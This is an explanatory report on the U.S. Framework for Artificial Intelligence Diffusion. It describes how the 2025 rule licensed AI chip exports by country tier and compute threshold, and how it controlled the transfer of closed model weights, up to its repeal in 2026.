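# The U.S. Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (January 2025)

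## Why the United States extended chip controls to the whole world

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, was a U.S. Commerce Department regulation issued in January 2025. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It also placed the first export control on the unpublished weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A new Commerce regulation repealed most of it on 19 November 2026.

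Earlier U.S. chip controls had covered China and other countries that Washington considered risky. The Diffusion Rule also covered sales to France and Japan, at least on paper. Officials extended the controls partly because of how export licensing works and partly because of what they had come to believe about very large clusters of chips.

### How a chip export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and shows which destinations need a licence. The most powerful AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a, and computers containing them under 4A090.a. If the buyer's country is not among the listed destinations, the exporter can generally ship without a licence, unless the particular buyer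 or use is restricted. If the country is listed, the exporter must apply to BIS for a licence unless the sale qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for sales that meet stated conditions. For many kinds of application, BIS starts from a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial.

Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, but the foreign direct product rule extends U.S. export law to goods that foreign factories make with controlled U.S. technology or equipment. Shipping a chip from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia can therefore require a U.S. licence.

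When a sale needs no licence, the seller does not apply for one, so BIS has no chance to check the buyer beforehand and the seller has to do it instead.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090.a depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the input numbers, so a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, exporters use the highest result. They also add up the results for all the processing units on the chip.

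The fastest version of the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia rates it at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a figure that already includes the factor of 2, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives the TPP. The government's figures imply the same value. The legal text sets the basic limit for one country at 790 million TPP, and *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the rule, gave that limit as 50,000 advanced chips, which works out at 15,800 TPP each.

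The control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. The H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at almost ten times the threshold, which is consistent with the lower one.

TPP is a rough measure because it counts peak arithmetic and ignores memory. It barely distinguishes the H100 from Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor but more advanced memory and runs trained models better. But TPP can be added up across many chips to give a single number for a whole data centre or country, which the Diffusion Rule needed.

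### What the earlier controls left open

On 7 October 2022 the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. BIS said China would use them to modernise its military, design weapons (including weapons of mass destruction) and run mass surveillance. The chip controls applied only to China and certain blacklisted organisations, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country could still buy the chips there.

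A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that route. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to more countries on its lists of security concern, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but excluding close partners. BIS reviewed applications for most of the added countries with a presumption of approval, and those for China and other arms-embargoed countries with a presumption of denial. The rule also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

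The 2023 rule closed the subsidiary route on paper, but enforcing it was difficult because sellers had to find out who owned their buyers. A seller shipping to a country outside the listed groups needed a licence only if the buyer had a Chinese parent. In January 2025 BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in a range of uncontrolled places to buy controlled chips. It gave no company names, dates or quantities, so its account does not show how many chips they bought or how many of those purchases came after the 2023 rule.

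The scale of demand was another reason for the rule. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis traces the Diffusion Rule back to the 2023 controls and describes southeast Asian governments investing heavily in data centres full of Nvidia chips. The Gulf states also wanted large numbers of chips. U.S. officials could rule on individual applications where a licence was required, but they had no published policy on how much computing power a country outside the circle of close allies should have.

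In October 2024 BIS tried to make some of these sales easier by opening its Validated End User programme to data centres. A company that passed a review and accepted security conditions could then receive chips without a separate licence for each order. The change applied to countries where exporters already needed licences, except those under arms embargoes, and added no controls on sales to countries where they didn't. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment.

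BIS described the Diffusion Rule as a logical extension of the earlier controls. Those controls rested on a finding that even a small number of advanced chips was dangerous in certain hands, while the new rule concerned large numbers of chips held by almost anyone.

### The security argument

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it extended chip controls worldwide in the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), beginning with the risks of advanced models. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI could support advanced military applications and powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance, and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. An April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report reached a similar view on weapons. As an example, BIS described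 a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives an amateur protocols and helps with troubleshooting.

These were forecasts. BIS wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities" and that government experts agreed the next generation would significantly lower the barriers, but the preamble contains no test results to support either claim.

The case for the controls also rests on the claim that frontier models need enormous clusters of chips. Leading developers had increased the computing power behind their largest models by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and were still multiplying it every year. Unlike algorithms, chips are physical objects that a government can count and license. If frontier models do require such clusters, a government that controls where the clusters are located also controls who can train the models.

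I would expect most disagreement about the rule to come down to this step, because so much hangs on it.

In a May analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise said the rule was based on the idea that scale would probably unlock major AI breakthroughs within the next decade. If developers learn to reach the same abilities with far fewer chips, a limit on cluster size restricts them less each year. BIS conceded part of this, writing that progress had resulted "partly" from more computing power and data, and crediting proprietary algorithms with some of the lead that closed models held over open ones.

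BIS was also concerned about the theft of model weights. A model's architecture and code are often public or open to reverse engineering, but without the trained weights the model's output is meaningless. Producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of work, but a thief can copy them with ordinary computer equipment and send the copy anywhere at once. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily. BIS concluded that even one theft could do extreme and lasting damage, since it would be hard to stop further copies from spreading.

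BIS therefore based its policy on physical location. It wanted large computing clusters to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and the weights of the most advanced U.S. models to leave the country only under strict security. The rule put no new restriction on people elsewhere using those models through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a model. This approach relies on developers' filters to stop people from misusing online models, for example to get help with a pathogen. Someone with stolen weights may not face those filters, but securing the weights does not prevent misuse by online users when the filters fail.

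BIS included allies because it reasoned that sending chips or model weights to any foreign destination adds some risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with good export controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where the chips were going and attach conditions. Exceptions would spare low-risk buyers most of the paperwork, and BIS expected only about 800 additional filings. Even so, every chip sale to a country not on the earlier lists now needed either a licence or an exception, whereas before it had needed a licence only if something about the buyer triggered the requirement.

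In public, officials stressed the danger of diversion to China. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) reported that the aim was to keep U.S. technology from reaching China through third countries. That aim does not fully explain the limits on friendly countries outside the group of 18 close allies. In choosing that group, BIS looked for safeguards against diversion, but also for an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. According to the Carnegie Endowment's January analysis, officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and deploy the most capable systems.

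### Keeping the lead while selling abroad

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told reporters on the eve of the announcement that the framework was meant to "preserve, protect and extend American AI leadership" (Breaking Defense, 2025) and to spread the benefits of American AI.

BIS treated U.S. leadership as a security interest in its own right, following the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the bureau its powers. It accepted that U.S. developers might have to build large clusters and store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also argued that foreign companies might discover uses that American ones would miss, mentioning drug development, climate modelling and personal tutoring. The rule therefore had to allow many chip exports, which it did through exceptions for small orders and close allies, and larger allowances for approved data-centre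 companies.

BIS also wanted the newest models and largest clusters to spread in stages, so that the government would have time to study the risks of each generation and develop safeguards before it became widespread.

### Who was responsible

BIS issued the rule, and Thea Rozman Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, signed it. Alan Estevez headed BIS as under secretary, and Gina Raimondo headed the Commerce Department. Estevez defended the policy at a Washington think tank that week, as The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025) reported.

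It is harder to establish who designed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had worked for a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and with the intelligence agencies, but the rule's preamble names no individual drafters. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists statements by Commerce officials Raimondo, Kendler and Julia Khersonsky, a deputy assistant secretary. Sullivan's briefing shows that the White House supported the rule and helped to present it. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the White House's National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, were likely involved given their jobs, but their jobs are weak evidence of who wrote what.

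### A rule for the next administration

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office. Agencies had consulted on it for a year, until the end of Biden's term, and Breaking Defense described months of build-up and debate before the announcement. The 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first, so BIS could issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. Such a rule would stay in place until someone acted to change it, whereas a proposal would have lapsed if the new administration ignored it. That was presumably part of the appeal, though officials did not give it as a reason.

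Companies then had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply, and the comment period closed the same day. They had a year, until 15 January 2026, to meet some of the security requirements for data centres and stored model weights. BIS said it allowed this time because the rule placed new worldwide demands on a fast-moving industry, which needed time to study it and respond.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security defended its quick action against China by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The Diffusion Rule instead addressed stockpiling by counting exports against the country limits from 13 January 2025, four months before companies had to comply.

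Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hoped the next administration would use the 120 days to hear from experts, industry and partner countries, and expected that it "may make changes as a result of that input" (Washington Times, 2025). The compliance date fell almost four months into Trump's term.

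## How the rule limited chip exports by country and company

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export chips to any destination, but few buyers would have needed to apply for one because most sales could go ahead under an exception or an advance approval. A buyer's options depended on where the chips were going, where the buyer's parent company was based and how much computing power it wanted.

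### Three groups of countries

People usually say the rule sorted countries into three tiers, as the Washington think tank CSIS did in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The rule's preamble instead refers to destinations listed in a supplement, those under an arms embargo, and all others.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two criteria, safeguards against diversion and firms likely to use AI in the allies' common interest, but it did not explain how it applied them to each country. CSIS noticed that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the Baltic states were missing, and inferred that Washington wanted partners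 whose re-export controls and enforcement closely resembled its own. This explanation is consistent with the diversion criterion but unconfirmed.

The third tier was Macau and the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its existing rules for them, with a presumption of denial for the most powerful chips.

Every other country fell into the second tier by default. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes this tier as ranging from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia. It also included India, Israel, Singapore and Poland.

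To count as a first-tier buyer, a company had to be located in a first-tier country and have its headquarters, and those of its ultimate parent, in first-tier countries too. A Polish company's data centre in Frankfurt therefore did not qualify, although a German company's did. Without this test, a company from anywhere could have bought chips through a German subsidiary, much as Chinese companies had bought them through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries.

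The equivalent test for companies with Chinese or other third-tier parents dates from November 2023 and has outlasted the Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied wherever the subsidiary was located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The limits on second-tier countries no longer apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule went back to requiring licences only for particular countries.

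### Sales that needed no licence

First-tier buyers could receive any number of chips under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). These sales were nearly unrestricted (the White House said they had no restrictions), but each buyer had to sign a one-time certification. The buyer promised not to pass the chips to a company based or located outside the first tier, or to any user or use that U.S. export law already prohibited. The buyer also promised not to rent the chips out so that a company from outside the first tier could train a model covered by the new control on weights. BIS could authorise departures from any of these promises.

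The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer's chips totaled at least 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS had justified the worldwide requirement partly by saying it wanted to see where chips were going, but among allies it would have received certifications only for very large buyers.

A second exception, Low Processing Performance (LPP), covered small orders from buyers outside the third tier, unless their parent company was in the third tier. It allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fall under this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Orders under the exception did not count against any country's limit.

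BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, obtain a statement that the order would not take the buyer over the limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days. BIS wanted advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

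This loosened the controls for some countries. CSIS pointed out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any controlled chip. They could now buy small quantities without one.

A factory in Malaysia might import thousands of processors, build them into servers and export the servers. A third exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), kept such chips from counting toward the country limits. It was open to private companies that were outside the third tier, had no parent company there and were not controlled by a foreign government. These companies could receive chips to develop, produce or store chips and computers. They could not use the chips for anything else, such as training a model, and the finished products had to go to customers outside the third tier. Sellers had to account for the chips entering and leaving each facility, updating their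 records at least every six months.

BIS also extended an older exception to every country outside the third tier. The exception was for powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in some gaming cards.

### Licences and the country allocation

A second-tier buyer without advance approval had to apply for an ordinary licence if it wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year. BIS would presume approval until the licences for that country added up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would then apply a policy of denial.

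This country allocation covered 2025 through 2027, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait, unless BIS changed the limit. Every second-tier country had the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Iceland's.

Each country's allocation was still a lot of computing power by the standards of 2023. CSIS estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Each chip has a TPP of roughly 5,000, so the cluster's total was about 125 million, less than a sixth of one country's allocation. BIS said the allocations would let companies in these countries develop any model short of the frontier, but all the unapproved buyers in a country would have had to share its allocation.

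Chips that a country imported before 2025 did not count toward its limit, and chips that failed, went missing or left the country stopped counting. Rhodium Group noted that chips below the control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count either.

Each licence application had to cover a single country and include a purchase order for the chips. Licences would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS planned to use the purchase orders to keep a public tally for each country. These requirements would also have made it harder for a company to reserve part of an allocation it had no immediate plans to use.

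BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100% if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said such governments would align their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. BIS had not listed any countries for a higher allocation when it published the rule.

The rule was unclear about whether country allocations applied to first-tier companies that wanted to build in the second tier on an ordinary licence. One paragraph set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in the first tier and mentioned no limit, but the next applied the country allocation to all shipments into a second-tier country. The allocation probably applied to these companies, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's published answers, any chips licensed to a company without advance approval count against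 the host country's allocation.

### Approved data-centre companies

A company could avoid the country allocation by becoming a Validated End User (VEU). The Diffusion Rule split BIS's existing VEU programme for data centres into two kinds of status. Once a company had either one, its new chips no longer counted against the host country's allocation.

National VEU status gave a company its own allocation in one second-tier country. The limit started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rose every quarter to about 4,273 million at the end of 2026, and was 5,064 million throughout 2027. These limits correspond to round numbers of chips. At 15,825 TPP per chip, about the value of an H100, they equal 40,000 chips at the start, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

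BIS said it had analysed how large a cluster developers needed to train the largest models and how fast such clusters would probably grow over three years. It then set the schedule about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The preamble does not give the underlying estimates, so outsiders could not check the 12-month figure. The limit also stayed flat for all of 2027, so the gap would have widened if the largest clusters had kept growing that year.

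BIS used National VEU allocations to limit the size of one owner's cluster, not a country's total. Several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with a full allocation, and one company could seek separate approvals in several countries. Companies that planned to own and operate a data centre together were supposed to apply jointly.

The rule was inconsistent about whether a National VEU also needed a deal between governments. Its section on applications said the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before granting the status, but the list of conditions at the end required an arrangement between the two governments for companies based in second-tier countries.

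Universal VEU status was for companies based in the first tier. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside the third tier, with limits that depended on how many chips it owned:

- It could keep at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the first tier.
- It could keep at most 7% in any single country outside the first tier.
- If it had its headquarters in the United States, it could keep at most 50% outside the United States.

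These shares covered all the controlled chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. The shares were close to the existing distribution of data centres. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and over three quarters was in the first tier as a whole.

BIS aimed to decide complete applications for Universal status within 30 days, but set no such target for National status. A Universal VEU still had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data centre.

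| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA exception | Companies based and located in the first tier | None | None |
| LPP exception | Any buyer without third-tier ties | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | Second-tier buyers without VEU status | 790 million per country for 2025–2027; up to 1,580 million with government assurances | 50,000; up to 100,000 |
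| National VEU | An approved company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | An approved company based in the first tier | 25% of its total outside the first tier; 7% in any one such country; for U.S. companies, 50% outside the United States | Depends on the company's total |

### Two worked examples

Suppose a Polish company with no advanced chips is considering three possible orders in the second quarter of 2025.

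An order for 1,000 H100s totals about 15.8 million TPP, so the company can use the LPP exception. The seller collects the company's statement and notifies BIS, and the order doesn't count against Poland's allocation. The company can buy about 700 more H100s that year under the same exception.

If the buyer orders 10,000 chips, the total is about 158 million TPP and the seller needs a licence. BIS presumes approval as long as the order fits within Poland's remaining allocation. The order uses a fifth of the TPP that BIS can license for Poland until the end of 2027.

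An order for 60,000 H100s comes to about 950 million TPP, which is more than Poland's allocation. BIS could license it only if the Polish government had secured a higher limit and other buyers had left enough of that limit unused. Otherwise the company would need National VEU status, which had a limit of exactly 60,000 H100s for that quarter.

For example, a U.S. cloud company that has Universal VEU status and owns the equivalent of one million H100s must keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It can put up to 250,000 in second-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it needs at least four of these countries to use the full 250,000. To have 80,000 in Malaysia, it would have to own about 1.14 million worldwide.

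For this company, Universal status allowed fewer chips in a single country than National status eventually would. A National VEU could have had 320,000 H100s in Malaysia by 2027, and 7% of a company's total exceeds that only if the company has more than about 4.6 million H100s. The main attraction of Universal status was that the company could expand into many countries without a new application for each.

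### Newer chips under a fixed limit

BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), so they covered fewer chips when the chips were more powerful. The country allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s, but CSIS calculates that it would have covered about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of the later GB300. The small-order limit of 1,700 H100s would have covered about 450 GB300s, and the 2027 National VEU limit of 320,000 H100s would have covered about 84,400 GB300s.

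A country with 13,200 GB300s would have had the same peak computing power as one with 50,000 H100s, and probably less equipment to house, so CSIS's description of the limits as shrinking is only partly right. A country under the limit would still have fallen behind countries without one, where companies could buy as many of the new chips as they could afford.

The National VEU schedule rose until 2027, which allowed for some of this growth. The Universal VEU shares adjusted automatically, because a company that bought more powerful chips at home could also install more computing power abroad.

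### What approved companies had to accept

In return for larger allowances, BIS asked VEUs to accept 19 conditions, a few of which applied only to Universal VEUs. Many concerned ties to China and the rest of the third tier. A VEU and its parents and subsidiaries could not have ties, such as joint research, to the military and military-intelligence users that U.S. export rules restrict. The VEU also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from third-tier companies. CSIS expected this to be difficult and expensive for companies in second-tier countries that had built cheap Chinese equipment into their infrastructure.

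Twice a year, VEUs had to report how many chips they had at each facility and which ones they had lost, broken or sold. BIS could audit their records and facilities. VEUs also needed a security plan for shipments and had to report thefts, losses and tampering within 30 days.

National VEU applicants had to list their current and potential customers and describe how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring ping times to nearby secure servers. Signals take time to travel, so a very quick reply means the chips are near the server.

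A VEU needed permission from BIS to train a model outside the first tier if the new weights control covered that model. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for training such a model to a company based outside the first tier. It could still rent out chips for running trained models. A National VEU with 320,000 H100s in Poland therefore could not have trained a frontier model on them without permission, even if they were enough to do so. BIS can count chips more easily than it can observe what they are computing, so the limit on quantity looks like a backstop in case someone ignored the training restriction.

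The physical and digital security rules were close to those for sensitive government systems. Data centres had to follow NIST 800-53, a U.S. government catalogue of security controls, at the level of FedRAMP High, the strictest standard for commercial cloud services that handle unclassified federal data. An accredited assessor had to certify compliance every year. The core server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

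Companies were not supposed to give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a third-tier country. People who had worked for other organisations based in those countries needed extra vetting.

VEUs also had to make sure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and refuse it further licences.

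## How the rule controlled closed model weights

The chip limits restricted who could build a large computing cluster. BIS also wanted to control the models trained on such clusters, so it created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of any unpublished AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Sending those weights to another country, or passing them to someone else within a foreign country, required a licence or an exception.

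The control covered the transfer of model weights but not the training of models. A Brazilian company that trained such a model on licensed chips and kept it in house needed no permission under 4E091, although the conditions of its chip license might have prohibited the training.

### Counting the operations

BIS illustrated the count with a simple network of N weights. For each piece of training data, producing an output takes 2N operations, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. Developers use the same approximation for language models, with data counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this formula, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of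 the threshold.

A second-tier country's entire allocation of 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, running at 40% of peak speed. A buyer that obtained most of those chips could therefore have trained a model above the threshold, although BIS intended the allocation only for models below the frontier.

Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing data did not. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it as well. Without these additions, a company could have stayed under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a much larger one.

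### Why BIS used training compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It wrote that researchers disagreed about whether extra weights or extra data helped more, but generally agreed that more compute improved a model of a given architecture. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they can usually predict whether a model will cross the threshold.

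BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for two reasons. A lower threshold would have achieved little, because companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and foreign developers also offered models of that size. BIS also believed that 10²⁶ operations marked the next generation of models, which was the generation that worried government experts.

### The two exclusions

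4E091 did not cover published weights, which anyone can download. It also excluded some closed models. To check whether a model was excluded, its developer would identify the most capable published model, according to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If the developer's own model took fewer operations than that estimate, the control did not apply. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to steal a closed model if a more powerful one was free.

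The effective threshold was 10²⁶ or the highest estimate so far, whichever was larger. It could only rise, because the estimate was not supposed to fall when algorithms improved.

A company could also train a published model further and keep the result closed. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the estimate for the best published model, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the legal text has 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

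Here is how the figures would change in an invented case:

| Event | Estimate for the best published model | Threshold for closed models | Extra training allowed on published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule begins | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| A better open model appears | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
| A new published method halves the compute needed | Stays at 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁵ |
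| A still better open model appears | 8 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need a licence until the better open model came out, and one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would need one until the release of the last model in the table.

The preamble describes this exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the legal text compares the number of operations used to train them. A developer that trained a model inefficiently might therefore need a licence for it even if it was worse than an open one. Efficient secret methods might also let a developer beat every open model and stay below the threshold.

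### Where the threshold would stand in late 2026

Open models have stayed close behind closed ones in capability. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier measured a gap of three months, and its *Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

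The difference in computing resources is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a leading open model. It was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and uses about 32 billion of its weights for each token. By the 6ND formula, its main training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold.

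If leading open developers had then quadrupled their training compute every year, they would be using about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, so the effective threshold would probably still be 10²⁶. By outside estimates, some closed models had already passed that threshold in 2025. The exclusion would have exempted few if any of them, even those that open models had since overtaken.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, could change this result. If the most efficient published way to match an open model involves distilling a large closed one, the provision on generated data might require adding the compute used to train the closed model to the estimate. The threshold could then rise to several times 10²⁶. The notes to 4E091 do not specify whether that compute counts.

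### Who could receive the weights

BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was based outside the first tier, because it considered even one theft of model weights too dangerous.

The preamble is inconsistent about the first tier. One passage applies the presumption of denial to every application, while another gives first-tier destinations a presumption of approval. The legal text sets no presumption for recipients based in the first tier, most of which could have used the AIA exception without applying for a license.

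For model weights, eligibility under License Exception AIA depended more on where the company was based than on where the weights were stored. A company based in the first tier could receive controlled weights at any site outside the third tier, provided the site met security conditions. Under the exception, a U.S. developer could therefore keep a copy of its model in its own data centre in Malaysia, but could not give one to a Malaysian company, even at a data centre in London.

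U.S. export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted permanent employees of first-tier companies from the weights requirement, so an American developer did not need a licence to share weights with its permanent Indian engineers.

The security conditions came from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the rules for approved data centres, and companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet them. Paragraph 14 required companies to meet the FedRAMP High standard, put the physical safeguards in place, and give weights the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Paragraph 18 required a programme against insider threats in addition to the staff vetting.

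Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over a network. Companies had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used, work out the output rate each connection to them legitimately needed, and cap the connection at that rate. Any connection through which someone could copy all the weights within six months at the permitted rate had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only returns the model's answers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending them in six months requires only about 127 kilobytes per second, much less than an ordinary home connection can carry, so the narrow interface requirement would have applied to most useful connections.

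### Models trained abroad or on rented chips

BIS extended the control to foreign developers through a new foreign direct product rule. The rule treated the chips and servers in a data centre as parts of a plant that produces weights. Any 4E091 weights that a company trained outside the United States were subject to U.S. export law if the chips used to train them were subject to that law and on the relevant control lists. BIS considered training at this scale impossible without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers used chips made with the help of U.S. technology.

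A French company that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia chips in Paris could have sent the weights to its own secure site in Brazil under licence exception AIA, but would have needed a U.S. licence to send them to a Brazilian bank. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware would not have removed it from U.S. jurisdiction. BIS might have had trouble enforcing these controls, because a company can copy weights without a shipment for customs officers to inspect.

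A U.S. cloud provider could train a model for the American subsidiary of an Indian company and hand over the weights in Virginia. Nothing would have left the country, but the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent. BIS added red flag 28, a warning sign for providers that help to train a controlled model when the customer or its parent is based outside the first tier. BIS said the provider should ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If it did, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that the guidance was meant to help cloud providers in the United States spot possible diversion. The flag did not prohibit the training, but BIS warned that a provider could be aiding a violation if the weights were exported without a licence.

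### Use through an API

The weights control left use through an API unrestricted, even for people who could not receive the weights.

The Trump administration briefly went further in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was doubtful because users receive answers but not the weights. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

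The rule left APIs open, which provided a way around the weights control. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities by querying them systematically. BIS required sites under its security conditions to protect their APIs against "model extraction attacks", but a developer serving foreign customers from an ordinary U.S. data centre had no such duty under the rule.

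### Weak points in the design

A compute threshold works best when methods stay the same, and BIS's own claim about performance assumed "a fixed model architecture". Methods have changed quickly. Kimi K2 is more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, although its main training took less than a tenth of the operations. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that closed models have not pulled further ahead of open models, given how much more compute their developers have. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) argues that once one developer has demonstrated a dangerous capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper, which steadily increases the number of actors with a reason to acquire it.

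BIS expected that better measures might become available and said it would consider them. The rule counted compute used for fine-tuning and generating data, which covered some of the ways to improve a model after its main training. It did not count the compute a model uses when answering questions, which can also improve results. Training compute was probably still the best measure to start with, since developers can calculate it before a model exists. But a fixed threshold would have needed revising every year or so, and the only automatic adjustment depended on open models.

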